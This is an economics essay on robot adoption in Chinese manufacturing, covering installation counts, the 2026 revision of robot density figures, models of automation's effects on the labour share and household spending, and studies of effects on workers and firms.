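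Factories in China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total. In 2025 they installed 354,000, or 59 percent, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The United States, the second-largest market, installed about 38,500. If no Chinese factory scrapped a robot in 2025, China would have had 2.38 million in operation at the end of the year. The IFR expects yearly installations in China to grow by an average of 5 to 10 percent through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At that rate, Chinese factories would install between 430,000 and 520,000 robots in 2029.

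China's robot production figures are much larger than its installation figures, and the two are easy to confuse. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly twice the number it installed, according to *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* (Liu, 2025). Exports explain part of the difference, and the official production count probably includes simpler machines that the IFR leaves out. Output rose another 34.6 percent in the year to August 2026, according to Huanqiu's *With 354,000 New Installations, China Remains the World's Largest Industrial Robot Market* (2026), but this growth is a poor guide to how fast Chinese factories are automating.

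Chinese makers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025, down from 57 percent in 2024. Their sales rose 15 percent, while foreign suppliers' sales rose 27 percent. Foreign suppliers gained share within industries, not because of a change in which industries were buying. If Chinese makers had kept their 2024 share of each large industry, they would have sold about 205,000 robots in 2025, or 58 percent of the total, instead of 195,000. One year is too short to call this a trend.

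### The revision of April 2026

Counting robots says little about how automated a country is unless one also knows how many people work in its factories. The usual measure is robot density:

robot density = industrial robots in use ÷ manufacturing employees × 10,000

For several years the IFR reported that China had one of the highest robot densities in the world. The IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* put China at 322 robots per 10,000 employees in 2021, ahead of the United States for the first time. The figure for 2023 was 470, and the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third, behind South Korea and Singapore.

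In April 2026 the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave a figure of 166 for 2024, which put China 22nd. It attributes the change to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The number of robots did not change. The IFR also reported that 166 was 17 percent higher than the year before, so the new figure for 2023 must be about 142, less than a third of the old one.

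Dividing the stock of robots by the robot density gives the number of employees behind each density figure. For 2024, 2,027,000 robots at 166 per 10,000 employees implies about 122 million manufacturing employees. For 2023, subtracting the robots installed in 2024 from the 2024 stock leaves at least 1.73 million. At 470 per 10,000, that implies only about 37 million employees. One likely explanation is that the employee count used for 2023 left out most workers in private firms, whom the statistics bureau has long reported separately from employees of state-owned, foreign-owned and other incorporated companies.

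The larger estimate of the workforce is much more plausible. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) puts manufacturing employment at 62 million in 2005 and 103 million in 2016. If it were only 37 million in 2023, China would have lost almost two-thirds of its factory workers in seven years while its factory output grew.

| Year | Old density | Revised density |
|---|---|---|
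| 2020 | – | about 78 |
| 2021 | 322 | – |
| 2023 | 470 | about 142 |
| 2024 | – | 166 |
| 2025 | – | 193 |

The 2025 figure comes from Evertiq's *Only Four Countries Have More Robotised Industry than Sweden* (2026), a Swedish report on the IFR's November release. China now ranks 19th. Its robot density has risen 147 percent since 2020, and the table's 2020 figure is calculated from that increase. The world average is 152, compared with 323 in the United States, 452 in Japan, 469 in Germany and 1,066 in South Korea.

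### Which claims survive

Claims about the number of robots are unaffected. China has the largest stock in the world, about 4.5 times Japan's in 2024, and it installs more robots each year than all other countries combined. Claims that China is automating quickly also hold, since its robot density has risen much faster than Europe's or North America's.

China had one robot for every 52 factory workers in 2025, compared with one for every 31 in the United States and one for every 21 in Germany. The claim that Chinese manufacturing is more automated than German, Japanese or American manufacturing was wrong, and China did not pass the United States in 2021. In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre 2026), Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, says China is likely to advance quickly at its present pace. Robot density rose about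 16 percent in China in 2025 and 5 percent in the United States. If both rates continued, China would catch up with the United States in about five years, though growth usually slows as the stock of robots gets larger.

The revision also changes how China compares with its own targets. Made in China 2025 aimed for 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020. On the revised figures, China was at about half that level in 2020 and passed 150 only in 2024. The later target was 500 by 2025, but the actual figure was 193. On the old employment count, density would have been about 550 in 2024, meeting the 2025 target a year early. Officials set both targets when published densities used the old count, so it would be unfair to call them failures, but targets that depend this much on how workers are counted are a poor measure of what factories have achieved.

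The new figures also warrant some caution. South Korea's reported density fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, about as many as usual. Korean factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots in a year, so the employment figures probably changed there as well. Small changes in the rankings are therefore not very informative. The Chinese revision is much larger, and the evidence on employment supports it.

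The revision means that robots have so far reached a smaller share of China's factory workforce than the old figures suggested, and that far more people work in factories that could still automate. With its present workforce and Germany's robot density, China would have about 5.7 million robots, more than the whole world has now.

### Where the robots are

Three industries bought 72 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025. The table's 2025 figures come from Xinhua and the rest from the IFR.

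| Industry | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Chinese makers' share in 2024, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | 59 |
| Cars | 57,200 | 78,900 | 31 |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | 90 |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | – | 80 |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | – | 100 |
| Wood products | 4,300 | – | – |

Chinese robot makers are weakest in the car industry, where foreign suppliers still sold more than two-thirds of the robots in 2024. They have done best in metalworking and in industries that had hardly used robots before. Installations in food and drink rose 86 percent in 2024, and China accounted for 95 percent of the world's new robots in textiles, leather and clothing. These newer markets are still small. The clothing and textile industries, which employ a great many people, bought about 2 percent of the robots installed in China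 that year.

Nobody publishes a count of robots by province, so their distribution has to be inferred from surveys and from where industries are located. In the employer survey that Cheng and colleagues used, more than 20 percent of the sampled firms in Huizhou, an electronics centre in the coastal province of Guangdong, had robots in 2015. None of the sampled firms did in Qianjiang, a city in inland Hubei that mostly makes clothes and leather goods. The gap probably remains, since electronics firms still buy many more robots than clothing firms, but it may have narrowed as cheaper Chinese robots reached the clothing industry.

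### Which firms bought robots in 2015

The same survey provides the first firm-level evidence on why Chinese manufacturers adopt robots. Interviewers visited firms in Guangdong and Hubei in 2016 and asked about the previous year. The survey sampled 20 districts in each province and 50 firms in each district, with larger employers more likely to be selected. Interviewers tried to interview the first 36 eligible firms in each district. They interviewed 1,115 firms, 84 percent of those eligible, and a sample of workers at each.

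Of these firms, 8.6 percent, or about 96, used robots. Because the sample overrepresents large employers, the share among all manufacturers was lower, and 8.6 percent is closer to the share of factory workers whose employer had a robot. The figure doesn't reflect how many robots each firm had.

Cheng and colleagues then compared firms in the same industry and province. The table gives the difference in the probability of using robots for each characteristic. For workers, capital, wages, resignations and manual work, this is the difference for a firm one standard deviation higher than another, a typical gap between firms. Every row except the first two also compares firms of similar size and capital per worker.

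| Characteristic of the firm | Difference in robot use, percentage points |
|---|---|
| More workers | +8.3 |
| More capital per worker | +3.7 |
| Higher wages | +3.1 |
| More workers resigning | +2.7 |
| More manual work | +1.5 |
| Chief executive in the Communist Party | +2.4 (uncertain) |
| State-owned | −4.2 (uncertain) |

Firm size mattered most in whether a firm used robots, which fits Ma's later finding that robot subsidies favour firms large enough to finance the machines. Among firms of similar size, those that paid more and lost more workers were more likely to have robots. Robot use had no measurable connection with whether a firm had quality controls or how many defective products it made. Fifteen percent of the firms using robots, about 14 firms, had received a subsidy for them.

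These are correlations from a single year, and some changed when Cheng and colleagues included all the characteristics at once. The link with wages became indistinguishable from zero, the link with resignations stayed the same, and the link with Party membership doubled to 4.8 points and became statistically significant. Party membership had no such link with spending on ordinary machinery. This might mean that well-connected firms found it easier to get help with robots, or that their managers were more eager to follow official priorities.

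Robot use was not linked to dismissals. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that robots had displaced few workers, since automation is more likely to cause dismissals than resignations, which are more likely to prompt it. I would not rely heavily on this inference, because about 31 percent of workers resigned in a typical year. A firm with that much turnover could cut its workforce by a quarter within a year by not replacing people who left, and the survey would record no dismissals.

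The survey describes a much earlier stage of adoption. Yearly robot installations in China have grown fivefold since 2015, and the stock of robots has grown sixfold since 2016, when it was about 340,000. The IFR counts robots rather than firms, so its figures don't separate growth from new users from growth at car and electronics plants that already had robots. The rise in robot use in the food, clothing and wood products industries suggests that at least some of the growth came from firms like those in Qianjiang, which had no robots in 2015.

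### AI in factories

By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The market research firm IDC puts adoption at 47.5 percent. Both figures could be right, because adoption rates depend on the firms surveyed and the definition of adoption.

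An official share of this kind counts every manufacturer above the revenue threshold equally, so the many medium-sized firms largely determine the result. Market researchers usually work with smaller samples, in which large firms and regular buyers of software tend to be more common. Suppose 10 percent of manufacturers are large, and 80 percent of them use AI, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The share for all manufacturers is then 30.5 percent, but a survey in which large firms make up 40 percent of the sample would give 47 percent.

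Different definitions of AI adoption could produce a gap of the same size. A factory might use a camera that spots scratches on phone cases, a chatbot that answers questions about repair manuals, or software that schedules the whole plant. A survey that counts trials and office chatbots will report much higher adoption than one that counts only systems running in production. Beijing's target of AI adoption above 70 percent by 2027 also gives firms and local officials a reason to count generously.

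The official figure leaves out manufacturers below the threshold, where adoption is probably lower. Neither figure measures how much work AI does in the factories that have it. Robot density at least measures the number of robots relative to workers, but the adoption figures count a firm with one AI inspection camera the same as one that has reorganised its production around AI. Adoption could therefore reach the 2027 target with little change in how many people Chinese factories employ.

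## How automation can reduce household income and spending

A robot usually takes over particular pieces of work rather than a whole job. Economists therefore treat production as a collection of tasks, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice, and ask which tasks firms give to people and which to machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the most widely used version of this approach, and apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*. In its simplest form, an industry spends the same amount on every task, and total wages are then:

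total wages = value added × share of tasks that people do

An industry's value added is its sales minus the materials and services it buys. The share of tasks that people do equals labour's share of that value added.

When machines take over tasks, workers' share of value added falls, which is called the displacement effect. If the machines are cheaper than the people they replace, costs fall, the industry sells more, and it needs more people for the tasks machines don't do. This productivity effect raises value added. Firms may also create new tasks for people, such as maintaining robots, which raises workers' share again.

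Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that even a strong productivity effect raises output per worker by more than it raises wages, so the labour share falls. They think new tasks for workers do more than productivity gains to offset automation's effects on labour. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks keep pace with automation.

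Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the percentage change in wages is the percentage rise in output per worker minus the percentage fall in the labour share. If output per worker rises 8 percent and the labour share falls 3 percent, pay rises 5 percent. Similarly, Chinese household incomes grew fast in the 2000s, but GDP grew faster.

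### A labour share that falls from 50 to 45 percent

If an industry pays out 50 of its 100 yuan of value added in wages, and machines then take over a tenth of the work that people did, the labour share falls from 50 to 45 percent. At that share, total wages return to 50 yuan only if value added grows to about 111 yuan.

| Growth in value added, % | Total wages, yuan | Profits and other income, yuan |
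|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| 11.1 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 66.0 |

If automation cuts labour's share of an industry's value added from 50 to 45 percent, total wages fall unless value added grows by more than 11.1 percent. If value added grows by 20 percent, total wages rise 8 percent and other income rises 32 percent. If new tasks bring the labour share back up to 47 percent, value added needs to grow by only 6.4 percent to keep total wages from falling.

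These amounts are in yuan, so they depend on prices as well as output. If an industry makes 11 percent more goods but earns 5 percent less on each, its value added rises only about 5.5 percent, and its wages fall to 47.5 yuan. As producer prices fell in recent years, many Chinese factories had to produce more just to keep their value added from falling.

The task model gives a rough estimate of how much automation alone could raise output in an economy whose workforce and amount of capital stay the same. If machines do the newly automated tasks at half the cost of people, output rises by only about 3 percent. For output to rise by 11 percent immediately, machines would have to do those tasks at about a ninth of the cost. The gains grow as firms build up more capital, which takes years.

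A five-percentage-point fall in the labour share is large for an entire economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites an estimate that the global labour share in the corporate sector fell by about that much between 1975 and 2012. A single industry that automates quickly could see the same fall much sooner.

### Machines that barely cut costs

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers without raising productivity much. A subsidy for machines tends to increase the use of so-so technologies, because the purchases that depend on the subsidy are those where, without it, the machine costs more than the labour it replaces.

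The table uses the earlier example of a robot bought with a 20 percent grant to compare a firm that would have bought the robot anyway with one that buys it only because of the grant.

| Yuan a year | Buys anyway | Buys because of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 100,000 | 66,000 |
| Full cost of the robot | 71,300 | 71,300 |
| Paid by the state | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Firm's gain after the grant | 37,300 | 3,300 |
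| Gain to the economy | 28,700 | −5,300 |

In the second case, automation costs the economy 71,300 yuan to do work that a person was doing for 66,000. The worker loses 66,000 yuan in wages, the firm gains 3,300, and there is no productivity gain to create work elsewhere.

This calculation assumes that the wage reflects what the worker could produce in another job. If factories are short of people and the worker moves to a job that produces 80,000 yuan a year, the economy gains from the subsidised robot. Subsidised purchases may also help robot makers learn and cut their prices. The loss arises only on robots that firms would not have bought without the subsidy, which are about two-fifths of the subsidised robots in Ma's model.

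Cheap loans and tax relief on equipment also favour automation, because they lower the price of machines relative to labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that firms may automate too fast and neglect other technologies that would raise productivity more.

### Where the money goes

Part of the money that a firm saves on wages pays for the machine. Some of this becomes wages at the robot maker or interest for a bank, and some goes to foreign suppliers. A supplier with few competitors can also raise its prices later. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes an economy that imports its AI, where displaced workers can lose twice, first when cheap AI takes their work and again if the supplier uses its market power to raise the price of AI.

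Suppose automation raises a firm's profit by 100 yuan and cuts its wages by the same amount. At the standard 25 percent rate, the state takes 25 yuan of the profit in tax. If the firm then pays a third of the rest to its owners, they get 25 yuan and the firm keeps 50. Workers would have spent about 67 of the 100 yuan, at the average rate for Chinese households. If the owners are wealthy and spend a fifth of their dividends, they spend 5 yuan, so household spending falls by about 62 yuan.

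The 50 yuan that the firm keeps still belongs to its shareholders, who might feel richer if the share price rises, but this has little effect on spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) estimates that one more dollar of AI profits raises consumption in the United States by about 1.6 cents once the stock market has priced in the profits. Chinese households hold much of their wealth in housing, so the effect in China is probably no larger.

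At a state-owned firm, the dividends go to the government instead. The government's budget determines whether households receive any of that money or of the tax. If the government used the tax in the same proportions as in Lu's estimate for the whole public sector, about 12 of the 25 yuan would reach households as benefits or public services.

A city that subsidises robots may not get its money back in tax either. The firm that buys a robot only because of the grant makes an extra 3,300 yuan a year and pays 825 yuan of it in profit tax. Over the robot's eight years, that tax adds up to 6,600 yuan, compared with a grant of 56,000 yuan. Employers' social insurance contributions also depend on wages, so a smaller payroll means less money for the pension and health funds.

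Competition can lead firms to pass the savings from automation on to buyers through lower prices. Chinese households gain from this to the extent that they buy the goods. If an industry exports 30 percent of its output, foreign buyers get 30 of every 100 yuan in price cuts, and some of the remainder goes to other Chinese firms, which may not pass it on. Workers who lose their factory jobs get only a small part of the gain, because it is spread over all buyers.

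Households as a group can recover what they lose to automation in several ways. Displaced workers may find jobs that pay as well. Prices may fall on things that Chinese families buy, or the state may spend the extra tax and dividends on pensions and health care. Firms may also invest their profits in projects that hire people. In Bayraktar's model, households differ in skill and wealth and cannot insure against losing their skilled jobs. Consumption falls when low-skilled workers lose many tasks, retraining gets harder, old equipment becomes obsolete quickly and few people own the profits. It rises when productivity gains are larger, fewer workers are exposed to automation and ownership is broader. Profits that go to owners outside the country's household sector are not part of household income. In a Chinese version of the model, this would include the profits of state-owned firms unless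 the government passed them on to households.

Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. China's high retained profits and large state sector would make the worse outcome more likely there, but its shortage of young workers makes it less likely, because new jobs should be easier to find.

### From income to spending

Manufacturing is about a quarter of China's GDP. If its labour share fell by 5 points with no growth in output, 1.25 percent of GDP would move from wages to profits. If households spent 62 yuan less for every 100 yuan moved, their consumption would fall by about 0.8 percent of GDP. This is significant, but small compared with the 19-point gap between China and the OECD average. Factory automation could plausibly widen the gap, but it can hardly be the main reason for it.

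Consumption falls less when workers and owners spend more similar shares of their income. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, assumes that workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners 20 percent. The figure for workers is too high for the average Chinese household, though perhaps not for poorer ones.

This calculation leaves out people who keep their jobs but worry about losing them. If they save more, their spending falls even though their income has not changed. Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers, each earning 100,000 yuan a year, replaces 50 of them, who find other jobs at half the pay. If those 50 cut their spending by two-thirds of their lost income, consumption falls by about 1.7 million yuan a year. If the other 950 save another 2 percent of their pay, it falls by a further 1.9 million, so the fear of automation can reduce consumption by as much as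 the job losses do.

Caution seems to be a stronger motive for saving in China than in the United States. *Knowing When to Splurge* (2021) cites a 2014 estimate that 80 percent of Chinese saving is precautionary, compared with roughly half in the United States. The estimate comes from a model of household preferences and is quite old, so the exact figure should not carry much weight.

How much people save depends on what they would receive if they lost their jobs. A worker who spends 5,000 yuan a month and wants to cover six months without pay needs 30,000 yuan in savings. If unemployment insurance would cover half of that spending, 15,000 yuan is enough.

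Income support for the poor generally depends on local household registration (hukou), so a migrant who loses a factory job in Guangdong may not qualify for any there. People in flexible employment, the official term for gig, part-time and self-employed work, usually pay their own pension and health contributions, and most have no unemployment insurance because no employer pays into it. A welder who becomes a delivery driver on the same monthly income therefore has reason to spend less. Poor health can add to the financial risk. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that robot adoption damaged the physical and mental health of manufacturing workers, and that constraints linked to hukou increased the harm.

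### The feedback argument

So far, the loss of demand happens once. Some writers argue that it feeds on itself, and in February 2026 an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah made the idea famous. Its story of an AI-driven crisis in 2028 "gripped Wall Street", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, put it. The argument is much older, and Imas traces versions of it to books by Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. It has five premises:

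1. A firm that replaces a worker with a machine keeps the whole cost saving.
2. The worker does not find equally well-paid work and therefore spends less.
3. The firm loses only a small part of the sales that disappear, because the worker bought mostly from others.
4. Every firm faces the same choice, so together they destroy more demand than any of them would want.
5. Weaker sales push firms to cut costs again by replacing more workers.

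Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn the first four premises into a formal model. An industry has N identical firms, and each decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s yuan, the wage minus the cost of the machine. It also removes ℓ yuan of spending on the industry's goods, which all N firms share equally. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how fast the difficulty grows. The solutions are:

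what each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

what would be best for all the firms together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

If a task costs 100 yuan in wages and 30 yuan with a machine, automating it saves 70 yuan (s). If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and would have spent half of the remainder on the industry's goods, the industry loses 35 yuan in sales (ℓ). With seven firms, each one bears only 5 yuan of this loss. If k is 100, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, which leaves both workers and owners worse off than if all the firms stopped at 35 percent, where profits would be highest. Firms that understand this still automate 65 percent, because that is each firm's most profitable choice whatever its rivals do.

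Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that only a tax on automation fully corrects the firms' incentives, and in this example the tax would be 30 yuan per task. A universal basic income would support workers' living standards but would not change how much each firm automates. China instead subsidizes automation. In this example, a subsidy of 10 yuan per task would raise the automated share from 65 to 75 percent.

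The cities that pay these subsidies have incentives much like those of the firms. A city gets the new factory, its output and some of the tax, but the goods sell all over China, and businesses elsewhere bear much of the loss in spending. Each city may therefore choose to subsidise robots even if the cities as a group would prefer to subsidise them less.

The model's result depends on its second premise, that displaced workers lose income. If they instead move into better-paid jobs, automation raises demand. In that case, the model implies that firms automate too little and that a subsidy is the right policy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers had large and lasting earnings losses in past episodes. Whether the model applies to China therefore depends partly on what happened to Chinese workers where robots spread.

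The example's numbers also favor the argument. People don't spend half their wages on one industry's products, so a loss of 35 yuan makes sense only if the industry represents most of the economy. Output is fixed in the basic model, so when demand falls, firms sell the same quantity at lower prices. The model therefore describes a price war with shrinking profits rather than a recession.

To show automation reducing output, a model needs wages and prices that adjust slowly. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents such a model, in which workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners save a larger share of their income as it grows. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40 to 43 percent, which would eventually allow the economy to produce 10 percent more. But if the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output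 falls by about 7 percent. Total wages fall by about 12 percent, because output is lower and workers receive a smaller share of it. Firms expect weak sales, so they do not invest in the extra capital needed to make the new technology profitable.

Neither model produces the endless spiral described in the fifth premise. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output falls to a lower level and stays there. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm's choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so their job cuts give it no reason to cut more. If wages fall as workers lose jobs, replacing workers saves less money, which slows automation. The fifth premise is therefore the weakest, though a permanent loss of demand would still be serious.

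### Investment, prices, new jobs and policy

Critics of the feedback argument, such as Albrecht (2026) in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, point out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If owners save their extra income instead of spending it, their saving funds investment. American technology companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, which supports demand.

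The argument that investment can replace workers' lost spending is weaker for China, where investment is already a very large share of GDP and has fallen in 2026. Owners need profitable projects to invest their savings in, and they may choose to invest in machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), savings increasingly go into the automated part of the economy as automation advances, so the investment that replaces workers' spending also reduces the need for workers.

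Fornaro and Wolf model an economy that does not trade, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry that sells only at home. China, however, can export what its households do not buy, so automation that weakens Chinese consumption may lead to a larger trade surplus rather than a slump. Those exports would keep factories busy but would not return the lost wages to households.

Albrecht's second reply is that prices act as a brake. When machines make goods cheaper, people can buy more of them. How far this helps depends on how much more they want, and Imas gives a formula for that case:

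output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average spending rate)

Imas starts from output of 100, a labour share of 60 percent and baseline spending, which is what people would spend whatever their income, of 38. Workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners 20 percent, so the average spending rate is 62 percent. If AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, output falls to 52.

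A more realistic fall in the labour share, from 60 to 55 percent, would reduce output by about 4 percent with Imas's other numbers unchanged. If cheaper goods also raised baseline spending by 10 percent, to about 42, output would not fall. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how people respond to lower prices. Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely, partly because people keep finding new things to want and partly because governments would step in. The formula also leaves out investment, so a small fall in the labour share could be harmless even if people bought few extra goods.

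The longest-standing reply to concerns about lost income is that automation will create new jobs. Albrecht gives the example of AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care work. Using AI for the care a person provides in an hour means giving up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who does the care gives up only one hour of coding, so it still makes sense for people to do it. Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026) reports a related view from Imas, that automating some tasks raises the value of work in which personal contact matters. This is a good argument that people will still have work, but a weaker one that their pay won't fall, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in some tasks. Household consumption will depend on the pay and insurance that come with the new jobs as much as on their number.

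Governments can also replace the missing demand. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the slump becomes a boom and workers' consumption eventually rises above its old level. Inflation may rise at first, and later the bank may be unable to cut rates far enough. Inflation is less of a worry in China, where consumer prices are rising slowly, but low rates are also less dependable there because they may lead households to save more.

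Fornaro and Wolf prefer to add an employment subsidy, funded by a tax on owners, which makes workers cheaper to hire and raises their income. In their model, the labour share then equals the share of tasks that people do divided by one minus the subsidy rate. An economy whose labour share has fallen from 50 to 45 percent could restore it with a subsidy of 10 percent of the wage bill, since 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. The subsidy would cost the state 5 percent of GDP, more than the IMF estimates China spends on all industrial policy.

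Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would give people a share of the growing income from capital. China's government already owns many of the companies such a fund would invest in, so it could start by paying more of their dividends into pensions.

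## What happened to workers as robots spread

In the task model, automation can raise or lower total wages depending on how much it increases output, so its effect on Chinese workers has to be measured. Surveys that follow workers show fewer jobs and lower hourly pay in cities where robots spread fastest. Records that follow firms show that robot buyers hire more people than other firms. Both findings can be true because firms that buy robots take customers from firms that don't.

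### Workers in cities with more robots

*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) follows 7,098 people aged 16 to 59 who had wage jobs outside farming in 2010. The data come from the 2010 to 2016 rounds of the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey in which Peking University interviews the same families every two years.

The survey does not record whether a worker's employer has robots, so the study measures each city's robot exposure instead:

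robot exposure of a city = sum over industries of (industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000 × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)

Suppose electronics has 10 robots per 1,000 workers, clothing has 1, and other industries have none. A city with 30 percent of its jobs in electronics and 10 percent in clothing has an exposure of 3.1, while a city with 5 percent in electronics and 35 percent in clothing has an exposure of 0.85. The job shares and worker counts stay fixed at their 2000 levels, so a factory that later cuts staff doesn't change its city's exposure.

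Giuntella and colleagues compare each worker's outcomes across years, after removing changes that affected the whole country. In effect, they test whether people fared worse in cities where exposure to robots rose faster.

Chinese robot purchases might still reflect something else that affected jobs, such as a local boom or a government campaign for one industry. The study therefore uses an instrument, a variable that predicts robot exposure but should have no other link with Chinese jobs. It replaces China's robots per worker in each industry with the average for nine European countries. If European car makers buy more robots, it is probably because robots have become better at making cars, which is unrelated to conditions in a particular Chinese city.

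The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 81.1% | −5.4 points, or −7% |
| Unemployed | 9.4% | +4.3 points |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 9.5% | +1.2 points (uncertain) |
| Hourly earnings | 19.6 yuan | −8% |
| Hours worked a month | 220 | +8% |
| Yearly earnings | 30,500 yuan | no clear change |

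The rows on pay and hours cover only people who still had jobs. They earned less per hour and worked longer, which Giuntella and colleagues interpret as an effort to make up the lost income. They already worked 220 hours a month, or about 51 a week, and the increase adds about four hours a week.

Taken literally, the estimates imply that 7 percent fewer people worked in these cities but each worked 8 percent longer, so total hours hardly changed. Because workers also earned less per hour, total wages would have fallen by about 7 percent.

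The pay figures are much less reliable than the job figures. Because of a technical problem, the 2016 survey round did not collect the income of people who had stayed in the same job, so the pay results cover only 3,874 people from 2010 to 2014. European robot adoption also predicts Chinese workers' exposure to robots less well in this smaller group. The best estimate for yearly earnings is a 7 percent rise, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If that rise were real, total wages would not have fallen.

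The study still finds job losses across many checks, including when it controls for each city's trade and foreign investment, leaves out electronics or cars, or uses job shares from 1982 instead of 2000. It also finds a large fall in employment when it compares only the first and last years.

The size of the job losses is less certain. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), an early version of the research, found a 3 percent fall in employment. It covered everyone from 16 to 65, including farmers and people without wage jobs, which probably explains much of the difference from the later estimate.

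The later estimate also looks large relative to the number of robots. If exposure rose by one standard deviation in a typical city between 2010 and 2016, and China had 300 million wage workers outside farming, a fall of 5.4 points would mean about 16 million lost jobs. That would be almost 50 jobs for each of the roughly 340,000 robots China had in 2016. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China* estimates that one robot replaces about 15 workers. Part of the larger figure probably reflects other changes in the same cities, including new machines that the IFR does not count as robots.

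Giuntella and colleagues cite reports that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015, but the whole country added only about 213,000 robots from 2013 to 2016. Even if Zhejiang had bought a third of them, each would have had to replace about 28 workers. The two million probably includes workers replaced by every kind of new equipment.

### Who lost most

Workers with a middle school education or less accounted for most of the job losses. Their employment fell by 7.2 percentage points, or 9 percent, for the same rise in exposure. Employment fell by 3.5 percent among high school graduates, and the study found no clear effect on people with at least three years of college.

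Employment fell by 9 percent among people aged 45 to 59, compared with 5 percent in the younger groups. Some older workers stopped looking for work. Men lost more jobs and more hourly pay than women, while women's hours rose more. Workers under 25 saw no clear fall in hourly pay.

Younger workers responded by learning new skills. In an average year about 4 percent of the sample took technical or work-related training, and higher exposure to robots raised this share by 1.1 percentage points. The increase was 4.2 points for people aged 16 to 24, and there was none for those over 45. Giuntella and colleagues also checked political and ideological training, which teaches no job skills, and found no change.

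Older workers were more likely to retire early, meaning before 50 for women and 60 for men. But early retirement rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 percent of the sample, so it accounts for very little of the fall in employment. Most people who lost work because of robots were looking for another job.

Giuntella and Wang found that migrants' share of the population fell in provinces that adopted more robots, which suggests some people went home or chose other destinations. But the later study found no effect on where the people in its sample worked. Giuntella and Wang also linked robot exposure to more strikes and protests, mainly over layoffs and pay.

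### Firms that bought robots

Studies of firms show more favourable results. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses records of the robots that Chinese firms imported from 2001 to 2012, when more than four-fifths of China's robots came from abroad. After firms began using robots, their employment, productivity, average wages and market share rose. Higher minimum wages led more firms to buy robots, especially large firms and those whose work was routine or labour-intensive.

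Firms with robots made and sold more, and the extra work outweighed the jobs the robots took over. This is consistent with the same group's estimate that a robot replaces 15 workers, which describes how many fewer people a firm needs to make the same output.

Zhang, Gan and Fan (2023), in *Do industrial robots affect the labour market?*, also used firm data and found that adopting robots raises a firm's employment by 31.65 percent. They attributed this to higher output and productivity and better products, and found that the gains favoured skilled workers. Wang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Revenue Effect of Industrial Robot Imports*, found that importing robots raised pay, mainly in foreign-owned firms and in industries that rely heavily on capital or technology.

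In a newer study, Xiao Ting, Chen Zhouyong and He Xiaogang tracked firms by province from 2015 to 2023 and estimated the robot prices they faced. A 1 percent fall in robot prices raised a firm's employment by about 0.008 percent, according to a summary of the paper by Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics. Production-line jobs declined while technical and sales jobs increased, and the overall gain was larger in coastal regions and low-tech industries.

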